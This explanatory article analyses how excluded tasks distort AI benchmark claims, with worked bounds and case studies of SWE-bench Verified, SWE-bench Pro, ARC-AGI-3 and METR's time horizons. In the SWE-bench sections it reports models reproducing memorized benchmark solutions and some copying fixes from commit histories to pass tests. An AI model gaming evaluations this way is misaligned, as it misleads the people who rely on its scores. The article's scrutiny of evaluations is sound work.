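# Exclusions in AI capability claims and the tasks they leave unmeasured

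## What an exclusion does to a score

Claims about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do are usually success rates on a set of tasks. For example, a company might say, "Our AI agent handled 90 percent of customer requests." Someone has to decide which requests count, and the company may have left out those that the system passed to human staff or that nobody had time to check afterwards. An exclusion is a task, case or condition that a claim or its test leaves out, and the remainder is all the excluded cases together. Before relying on the 90 percent, a reader needs to know how large the remainder is and why the company excluded those requests. Ideally, the reader would also know how the system does on them. "Handled" needs a definition too, since the system can close a conversation without solving the customer's problem.

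Many published figures of this kind come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems with each other and over time. Some benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. Others test AI agents, which are systems that work towards a goal through a series of actions, such as opening files or web pages, and choose each step based on the result of the last. Because there are thousands of attempts to grade, benchmark builders rely on automated scoring, in which a program, such as a set of software tests, grades each attempt without human judgement. Automated scoring is cheap and applies the same rule to every attempt, but it excludes tasks whose success a program can't check, before any model is tested.

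### Four reasons for leaving a case out

Suppose the invented company received 1,000 requests. It counted 800 of them, and its agent handled 720 of those, which gives the 90 percent. It excluded the other 200 for four reasons, and each reason supports a different guess about how the agent would have done on those requests.

Twenty requests were broken. A broken task is a test item that rejects correct answers, accepts wrong ones, or gives too little information for anyone to solve it. Here the company had recorded the wrong resolution as the correct one, so an agent that resolved the request correctly would have been marked as failing. Dropping such items is sound practice, and an item's being broken is not evidence that a repaired version would be hard. But auditors who inspect only the tasks that systems fail will catch the items that reject correct answers and miss the items that accept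 wrong ones, so removing what they find can only raise the score. Complicated tasks also give a test writer more chances to make mistakes, so difficult tasks may be overrepresented among the broken ones.

Another sixty were long disputes that were valid but laborious to score, because somebody would have to read weeks of correspondence to decide whether the agent had settled the matter. Tasks that are laborious to grade tend to be longer and more complex, but this is only weak evidence that the excluded tasks are harder, since a task can be hard to grade and easy to do. A program can instantly check a long multiplication but has no good way to check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. A language model may well be better at writing the letter. Excluding tasks that are laborious to grade also tends to remove the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up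 a real share of the work, because each kind would need its own grading scheme.

A cost limit can exclude whole systems as well as tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI family of reasoning tests, ranks results on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which a note on the page limits to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Two runs of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If applied strictly, the limit would exclude one of the best results anyone has had on the test.

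Fifty requests fell outside the agent's intended use because the company built it for orders and refunds, and these customers wanted legal advice. Developers often exclude tasks where they know or suspect that performance drops, or where a mistake would be expensive, so it is reasonable to expect the excluded tasks to be harder. But some exclusions come from a regulation or a lack of testing, and then performance on the excluded tasks is unknown, not necessarily poor. How much an exclusion matters depends on the reader, and this one makes no difference to a shop whose customers never ask legal questions.

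The agent declined the last seventy requests and passed them to a member of staff. An agent that declines when it is unsure excludes the requests it is likely to fail, and nothing else on this list gives a stronger reason to expect poor results on the excluded requests. A refusal on policy grounds gives no such reason, because the agent may be able to do what it refuses to do. Customers can also decline to use the agent. A customer who immediately demands a human may have a very simple request, and excluding it would make the agent look slightly worse than it is.

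The conditions of a run also limit what a score shows, even when no task is missing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. The model scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with an adapted setup that carried its reasoning over from one move to the next.

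### The arithmetic

Coverage is the share of all relevant cases that the test or claim includes. The included score is the success rate on the cases that somebody counted. With those two terms the overall rate follows:

overall success = coverage × included score + (1 − coverage) × success on the remainder

This equation is arithmetic that holds for any success rate, and it doesn't depend on a theory of AI. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, the economist Charles Manski (2003) starts from its general form, the law of total probability, for a population in which researchers observe only some outcomes. The researchers can tell from the data how many outcomes are missing and how the observed ones turned out, but not how the missing ones turned out.

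Even so, the success rate on the excluded cases must be between 0 and 100 percent. If every excluded case failed, the second term is zero and the overall rate is coverage × included score. If every excluded case succeeded, the overall rate is coverage × included score + (1 − coverage). These two rates are the worst-case bounds. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) credits Manski with first deriving bounds of this type, in 1990, for a related problem in which the data don't show how untreated people would have fared with treatment. The field that grew around such problems is called partial identification, the study of what data can establish about a quantity when they can't determine its exact value.

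For the invented company, coverage is 80 percent and the included score is 90 percent. The lower bound is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the upper bound is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. So the agent's success rate over all 1,000 requests lies between 72 and 92 percent. The advertised 90 percent is 2 points below the top of that range and 18 points above the bottom.

The bounds are 20 points apart, which is exactly the excluded share. Neither the included score nor more data of the same kind changes that gap. If the company counted 80,000 requests out of 100,000, the gap would still be 20 points. Manski separates the two problems for this reason, since a larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't reveal outcomes that nobody observed. A margin of error calculated from the counted cases alone covers only sampling error.

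Suppose now that somebody goes back and scores the 200 excluded requests, and the agent succeeds on 30 percent of them. The overall rate is 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The counted requests contain 80 failures and the excluded ones contain 140, so the excluded fifth holds 140 of 220 failures, or about 64 percent. Other results for the remainder give other pictures, with the same 90 percent on the front page each time:

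| Success on the remainder | Overall success | Share of all failures in the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 70% | 86% | 43% |
| 60% | 84% | 50% |
| 30% | 78% | 64% |
| 0% | 72% | 71% |

All of this assumes the coverage is known. In Manski's setting it is, because the researcher can count the missing outcomes. But a company may not know how many requests never reached its records, and a benchmark builder rarely has a list of all the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. If the coverage is somewhere between 60 and 90 percent, the same included score of 90 percent allows an overall rate from 54 to 94 percent.

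Exclusions do more harm to comparisons between systems than to single scores. Suppose a rival company reports 85 percent on 95 percent of its requests. Its score on all requests could be anywhere from about 81 to 86 percent. That range is much narrower than the first company's 72 to 92 percent but falls entirely inside it, so these figures don't show which agent is better. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* recommends checking the result under two opposite extremes, first assuming that every missing patient in one group did well and every missing patient in the other did badly, then assuming the reverse. If the treatment comes out ahead in both cases, the missing patients could not change the conclusion that it is better.

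When a model fails to produce complete output, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect, which amounts to publishing the lower bound. This rule is severe but hard to game, since a system gains nothing by skipping tasks it finds difficult. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, a simulation study of diagnostic tests, similarly finds that the worst-case method works very well as a lower bound but is likely to give a biased estimate of the true rate.

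The standard complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are "often too wide to be informative" (Jiang and Ding, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, 2018). A 20-point range is not much help to someone choosing a supplier. Jiang and Ding narrow the bounds by using additional information, and the reasons for exclusion can serve this purpose. For a shop that expects no legal questions, the 20 broken requests and 50 legal ones among the company's 200 exclusions are irrelevant, which leaves 930 requests. The 70 that the agent passed to staff count as unhandled, because the claim was about what the agent handles. Only the outcomes of the 60 long disputes remain unknown, so the overall rate lies between 720 and 780 out of 930, or 77 to 84 percent. This reduces the range from 20 points to under 7 without scoring any more requests.

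A critic can dispute each step of that narrowing, such as whether the 20 were really broken or whether the shop will really get no legal questions. Manski calls the general principle the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Quoting the included score as the overall rate is the least credible option because it requires the strongest assumption, that the remaining tasks would have gone exactly like the included ones.

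### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians have terms for the ways that assumption can hold or fail. The terms are badly chosen and confuse even researchers who use them, so Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain them through an imagined conversation between a clinician and a statistician.

Outcomes are missing completely at random when the missing cases are a random subset of all cases. If a server fault wiped 200 of the company's 1,000 records regardless of their content, the lost requests would resemble the surviving ones, and 90 percent would be a fair estimate for both. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* notes that scoring only the complete cases is sure to be unbiased only when outcomes are missing in this way, and calls the practice's popularity undeserved.

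Outcomes are missing at random, rather than missing completely at random, when the excluded cases differ from the included ones but other recorded facts fully explain the difference. Suppose the company had 750 short requests and 250 long ones. It counted 700 of the short requests, of which the agent handled 95 percent, and only 100 of the long ones, of which the agent handled 55 percent. Together that makes 720 successes out of 800, or 90 percent. The excluded requests are a harder mixture, with 50 short and 150 long. If length fully explains the difference, an analyst can correct the score by applying each success rate to the excluded requests of the same length. Adding 95 percent of 50 to 55 percent of 150 gives 130 successes out of 200, so the rate is 65 percent for the excluded requests and 85 percent overall.

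Outcomes are missing not at random when the chance of exclusion depends on the outcome itself, even after the analyst has allowed for everything on record. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives the example of a health questionnaire that patients are less likely to complete when they are in poorer health. The same problem arises when an agent hands over the requests it would have got wrong. Among long requests of identical length, it keeps those it can manage and hands over the others, so 55 percent is too high an estimate for the ones it hands over. The true success rate on those might be 30 percent, which would bring the overall figure back to 78 percent.

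So the same 800 counted requests are compatible with an overall rate of 90, 85 or 78 percent, and no analysis of those 800 alone can show which is right. *The current practice of handling and reporting missing outcome data*, a review of clinical trials, states that researchers cannot definitively determine from the available data which kind of missingness they have. For the middle case, Manski proves that no pattern in the observed data can refute the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. People can argue that the assumption is more or less plausible, for instance by asking why each case went missing, but they need new information to test it.

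Measuring a small part of the remainder is often enough to estimate the overall rate closely. If the company drew 50 of its 200 excluded requests at random, had the agent attempt them and paid someone to score the results, and 15 succeeded, the estimated success rate for all 200 would be 30 percent, with a margin of roughly 13 points either way. Since the excluded requests are only a fifth of the total, that margin shrinks to under 3 points in the overall rate, narrowing the possible range from 72 to 92 percent to about 75 to 81 percent. The draw has to be random because a sample chosen for ease of grading would again leave out the requests that are hard to grade.

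### Two meanings of "failures concentrate in the remainder"

People who distrust benchmark scores often say that the failures are in the part nobody measured. This can mean that the system fails more often on excluded cases than on included ones, or that most of its failures occur on excluded cases. The first claim compares failure rates and the second compares numbers of failures, and either can be true while the other is false.

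At 80 percent coverage, the invented agent fails on 30 percent of excluded requests, three times its 10 percent failure rate on included ones. Excluded requests still account for only 60 of its 140 failures per 1,000 requests. Because there are a quarter as many excluded requests as included ones, they account for more than half of the failures only if their failure rate is more than four times as high. In general, the ratio of the two failure rates must exceed coverage divided by (1 − coverage), which is 19 at 95 percent coverage. An agent that scores 90 percent on included requests cannot reach that ratio, since even failing every excluded request would add only 50 failures per 1,000 requests, compared with 95 from included ones.

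Excluded requests can also contain most of the failures when they are slightly easier than the included ones, if there are enough of them. If a company counts only 300 of 1,000 requests, and the agent succeeds on the same 90 percent of those but would succeed on 92 percent of the other 700, the excluded requests would contain 56 of the 86 failures.

The second reading also gets easier to satisfy as systems improve. If a test covers 80 percent of requests and the system scores 99 percent on those, they produce 8 failures per 1,000 total requests. The excluded requests account for most of the failures once their success rate drops below 96 percent, which most people would call excellent. Finding that most of a very good system's failures lie outside its test is therefore weak evidence that the untested cases are hard. Someone deciding whether to trust the system with a particular excluded case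 needs the failure rate, while someone deciding where to put human checkers also needs the number of failures.

### Disclosed once, then dropped

Readers cannot do this arithmetic if they don't know about the exclusion. A developer can clearly state in a paper's methods section that the score covers 80 percent of requests, while the press release gives only the score of 90 percent. The paper is accurate, but most people will read the press release instead.

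A difference in setup affected scores on ARC-AGI-3 much as missing tasks would. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two scores on the day the model launched: 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's adapter. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between requests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between the 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had printed those two numbers together without noting the difference in harness. With both models on the standard harness, the scores were 62.7 and 7.8 percent, still a very large increase.

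OpenAI had hidden nothing about the adapter, which relies on documented features that any developer can use. For developers who plan to use them, the higher score may be more relevant. ARC Prize promised to publish both results side by side from then on, and its leaderboard explains the two setups. But the summary table on ARC Prize's *Results* page has only one ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in an entry dated 17 November 2026, without mentioning the setup.

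## SWE-bench Verified: removing coding tasks judged unfair

For about two years, AI companies usually announced new coding models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software developers review a larger benchmark and reject the roughly two thirds of tasks they considered unfair. Some companies then left out a few more tasks that would not run on their computers. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that about a sixth of the 500 tasks were also unfair.

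### From a bug report to a hidden test

The larger benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A user of a project posts an issue, a report of a bug or a request for a feature. Somebody then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. A good pull request also contains tests, short programs that run the code and check the results. SWE-bench uses accepted pull requests of this kind from 12 projects written in Python.

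Each task starts with the project's code as it was just before a human fixed the issue. The AI agent receives this code and the text of the issue, and has to edit the code. It sees neither the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch, nor the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check that the problem is gone. Others pass both before and after the patch, and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

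Developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting named "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test passes only if the code issues a warning in their exact words, including the version numbers in which the setting became obsolete and would disappear. An agent could sensibly read the complaint as a request to make the setting work, but that fix would fail the test.

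### The 2024 filter

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and randomly selected 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed. The developers could also report other serious faults, and they estimated how long an engineer would need to complete each task.

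OpenAI then kept the most severe of the three ratings, so one objection was enough to remove a task the other two developers thought was fine. This rule discards many sound tasks. If each developer wrongly objected to one sound task in five, independently of the others, the rule would discard 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter probably removed too many tasks, but accepted the loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained.

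The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and the filter removed 68.3 percent in all, leaving about 539. To get down to 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

Despite that preference for long tasks, the share of tasks estimated to take more than an hour fell from about 22 percent to 9 percent. Roughly 377 of the 1,699 tasks were that long, and 45 of them, or about 12 percent, reached the final set, compared with about 37 percent of the shorter tasks. The developers may have been right to exclude every long task they removed, since a bigger change gives the tests more unstated details to depend on.

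Scores rose sharply after the filtering. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark with its best open-source harness, and 33.2 percent of the filtered set.

### Impossible tasks or merely hard ones

OpenAI expected readers to suspect that it had made the test easier, so it compared scores before and after filtering among tasks of the same estimated length. Scores rose, most clearly in the two shortest bands, which contain most of the tasks. They would have stayed the same if the filter had only shifted the mix towards short tasks. OpenAI took the rise as a sign that the filter had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

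The published figures support part of this defence. If GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks longer than an hour, its overall score of 16 percent would mean it solved 20.6 percent of the shorter ones. At that rate, it would score 18.7 percent on a set in which 91 percent of tasks are short. The smaller share of long tasks can therefore explain less than 3 of the 17 points that GPT-4o gained.

But the removed tasks were not all impossible. GPT-4o's 33.2 percent on the surviving third of the tasks accounts for about 10.5 of its original 16 points, so the other 5.5 must have come from the removed two thirds, a success rate of roughly 8 percent on those tasks. The estimate is rough because the two scores come from separate runs, and some of those successes may be wrong fixes that passed weak tests. Others were probably on decent tasks that a single developer had objected to.

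OpenAI's comparison within bands also doesn't show whether a removed request was impossible to work out or just needed some thought. When the developers estimated how long a task would take, they had to assume that the task was sound and that the engineer could figure out the solution. A confusing request with a ten-minute fix therefore belongs in the easiest band, and removing it raises the score in that band in either case.

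The difference matters to someone considering an AI agent for work, because programmers often have to work out what a vague request means. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) pointed out that the filter favours clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions. The filter also removed issues that an engineer with more context might have solved.

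The objection is fair, but it clearly applies to only a small part of what OpenAI removed. Complaints about tests affected 61.1 percent of all tasks, so at most 7.2 percent of all tasks were removed without such a complaint. Skill at interpretation is little help when a test requires wording that people agreed on in a conversation outside the task. A human engineer who couldn't understand a request would ask the person who made it. SWE-bench gives the agent nobody to ask, so putting the vague tasks back would not measure skill at interpretation either.

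### Tasks that would not run

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a headline score of 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 tasks after excluding 23 for infrastructure reasons. OpenAI describes the excluded tasks in a caption as problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", but in a footnote as problems that "could not run on our infrastructure". These reasons differ because a task whose reference solution passes nine times out of ten does run, and excluding it requires a judgment about how often the solution must pass.

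GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks. Its score on the full set of 500 would be about 71.5 percent if it failed all of the other 23 and about 76 percent if it solved them all. A rival model that scored 74 percent on all 500 tasks might therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than GPT-5, and the two published scores aren't enough to tell which.

OpenAI listed the 23 omitted tasks by name. Seven come from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from the web framework Django, even though Django supplies nearly half of the benchmark. The omissions are not a random sample, probably because some projects are harder to install than others, but how hard a project is to install is a poor guide to how hard its bugs are to fix.

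Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists GPT-5 at 69.0 percent on all 500 tasks with a very simple harness. That is 2.5 points below the worst case of 71.5 percent, so at least that much of the gap must come from something other than the 23 tasks, such as the harness, chance variation, or the special prompt in which OpenAI told GPT-5 to verify its solutions thoroughly.

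Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs, typically because the tests need network access or the required software versions conflict. To check whether this affected scores, it used results from a leaderboard on which SWE-bench's own team runs models with only a command line. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9 percent on that leaderboard on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8 percent without the 16. Those figures imply that it solved nine or ten of the 16, about the same rate as on the other tasks.

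Excluding these tasks therefore didn't hide failures, at least for this model. Epoch AI also found that each of 11 of the 16 tasks had been solved by at least one run on the leaderboard. That is weaker evidence, because one success among many attempts doesn't show that a task is easy, and no run had solved the other five. But even if a model failed all 16 and solved everything else, leaving them out would raise its score by only 3.2 points. If OpenAI's 23 tasks were similar, GPT-5's score on the full set would have been within about a point of the advertised one.

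These exclusions can also be temporary. Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on 489 of the 500 tasks, then fixed the problem and ran all of them for later models.

### The audit of 138 failures

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

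The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49, the tests required details of the code that nobody had specified. In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 had various other flaws. OpenAI considered the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user wanted the diagrams to show the data types declared in the code. The person who made this change put some of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. If an agent gets the diagrams right but gives its function another name, the tests crash before checking any diagrams. Three developers had cleared this task in 2024, under a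 rule that a single objection would remove it.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before. They had inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of the 40 (35 percent) invalid. They were deliberately strict because they wanted an upper limit. Two careful reviews of often-failed tasks reached quite different rates, which suggests that experienced people disagree about which tasks are unfair and which are just hard.

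Both reviews covered only failures, so they could find tests that reject correct solutions but not tests that accept incorrect ones. Dropping the tasks they found would tend to raise scores. OpenAI's engineers did not re-examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. If the tests for 5 percent of those tasks accepted incomplete fixes, models would get undeserved credit on about 18 tasks, and this audit would have missed them all.

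Some errors do favour the models. Brand and Denain cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which some patches that passed the benchmark's tests broke other parts of the project. The next section, on METR's time horizons, covers whether maintainers would accept such patches. OpenAI wanted to understand the models' failures, so it made sense to audit them. It then stopped reporting the benchmark rather than using the audit to claim a higher score.

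### How could a model score 97 percent?

If 82 of the 500 tasks were impossible, no honest score could exceed 83.6 percent. The best score in February 2026 was just under that maximum. But as of 1 September 2026, Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent. The leaderboard's breakdown by difficulty (194, 261, 42 and 3 tasks) adds up to the full 500, so Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed tasks, it must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. Seven models on the same leaderboard scored 95 percent or more, and each must have solved at least 57 of the flawed tasks.

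The same arithmetic shows how much the flawed tasks matter at different scores. All the models in this table used the same simple harness:

| Model | Score on all 500 tasks | Flawed tasks it must have solved | Possible score on the other 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 0 or more | 63–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 0 or more | 79–99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 or more | 86–100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 67 or more | 96–100% |

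Dropping the flawed tasks could have completely changed how GPT-5's result is interpreted, but it would barely change Claude Opus 5's score. It is unclear from that score how any model passed tests that were supposed to be nearly impossible.

One answer is contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. SWE-bench uses public code, which AI companies train models on. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when Django introduced it, which the model could have learned from the project's release notes.

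OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that would bring out memorized details. All three models reproduced some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from inside one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a Django task and its solution after receiving little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, but a separate check looked for cases where it had given too much away.

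Contamination distorts results most on tasks with unfair tests. A good programmer can solve a fair task without having seen the answer, but on the pylint task, a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` has an advantage that programming skill cannot replace.

This experiment shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. Anthropic tried to estimate the effect in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It had a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the model that wrote the patch had memorized the answer. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the tested models' patches looked suspicious. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A strict filter removed 8 to 15 percent of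 the tasks from each of three SWE-bench versions and reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points.

Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement. But it also reported that as it put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' success rates fell while Claude Mythos Preview's did not. This is what one would expect if the model had memorized some of the harder solutions. This kind of filter works best on copied code and could easily miss a model that has memorized one required name and writes everything else itself.

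Alternatively, the audit may have been too strict, and many of the 82 tasks may have been hard but fair. For example, names in code follow patterns, and the tests for the pylint task also load a function named `get_visibility` from the same file, so `get_annotation` is a fairly reasonable guess. OpenAI itself acknowledged that some models might come up with the right function. Better models may be better at guessing what a project's developers would do.

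Claude Opus 5 must have solved at least 34 of the 49 tasks whose tests require unstated details, and lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain all of those solutions. Contamination probably explains many of them, given that GPT-5.2 recalled such a detail in its reasoning, but nobody has shown how many.

Someone with the list of 82 tasks could make progress on this by reading the best models' answers to each one. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the finding without the labels for individual tasks. OpenAI had released all of its developers' annotations in 2024. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include a record of its audits and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score for that part.

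### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended that other companies instead report SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built on the same principle but with harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only Python. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

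The best score on the public set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, starting before OpenAI's recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company audited the benchmark much as it had audited the benchmark's predecessor, but this time also looked for tests that were too lenient. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken.

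Others had already found problems with SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit of the whole set, in which the auditor rated 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable as written. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of every change to the code. Epoch AI guards against this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting commits made after the date of the issue and cutting off network access.

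The new audit looked for lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, and found some. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, or about 69, while the AI agents and researcher put the figure at 4.1 percent. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score. A model at 80.3 percent solves 587 tasks and fails 144. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 105 of them, and its score on the other 482 could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent.

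Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-bench Pro score because of evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI retracted the recommendation and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

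## METR's time horizons: tasks that a program can score

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. This gives an indication of how hard the tasks are, which a score of 80 percent on a coding benchmark does not. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure, called the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's chart of these horizons against models' release dates has spread far beyond the people who read its papers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people post screenshots of it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR can only use tasks that a program can score,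 and much of what knowledge workers do can't be scored that way.

### How METR computes a horizon

The suite METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow times. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length.

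The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The formula that METR gives in a March 2026 analysis is equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore half an hour.

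The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though the name leads many to think it is how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

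### What the suite leaves out

A program can score a task only if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as success. METR also wants its tasks to be fair to agents and people who have never seen the project. So it makes the tasks self-contained and well-specified, with instructions that state the goal, the inputs and the success criteria at the start.

METR's task suite excludes tasks with unclear goals. A customer who complains that a website feels slow hasn't said which page, on which phone, or how fast would be fast enough, and finding out can be most of the job. The suite also excludes work that depends on prior context, such as knowing what the team tried last year and why it gave up. No task involves a conversation with another person during the work, and none has a result whose quality only a person can judge, such as the clarity of a manual.

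The lack of context also affects the human times. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do what an experienced employee does in two hours.

How models are trained gives METR a better reason to expect poor results on tasks that a program can't score than the difficulty of scoring them does. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program often rewards the successes. Any task that a program can score can become training material, so models get the most practice on the kind of task that METR has to use.

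No one knows how much real work the suite covers, so the best option is to measure parts of the work it leaves out. METR has done much of that measurement itself.

### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Kwa and colleagues first compared tasks within the suite. They scored all but the shortest on 16 "messiness" factors, features that make real work harder than a neatly defined exercise. These include mistakes that the agent can't undo, an environment that changes while it works, and the need to coordinate with others in real time. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length. But their success rates rose over time at a similar pace on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

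This is good evidence that moderate messiness lowers scores without stopping progress. It is much weaker evidence about very messy work, because no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness.

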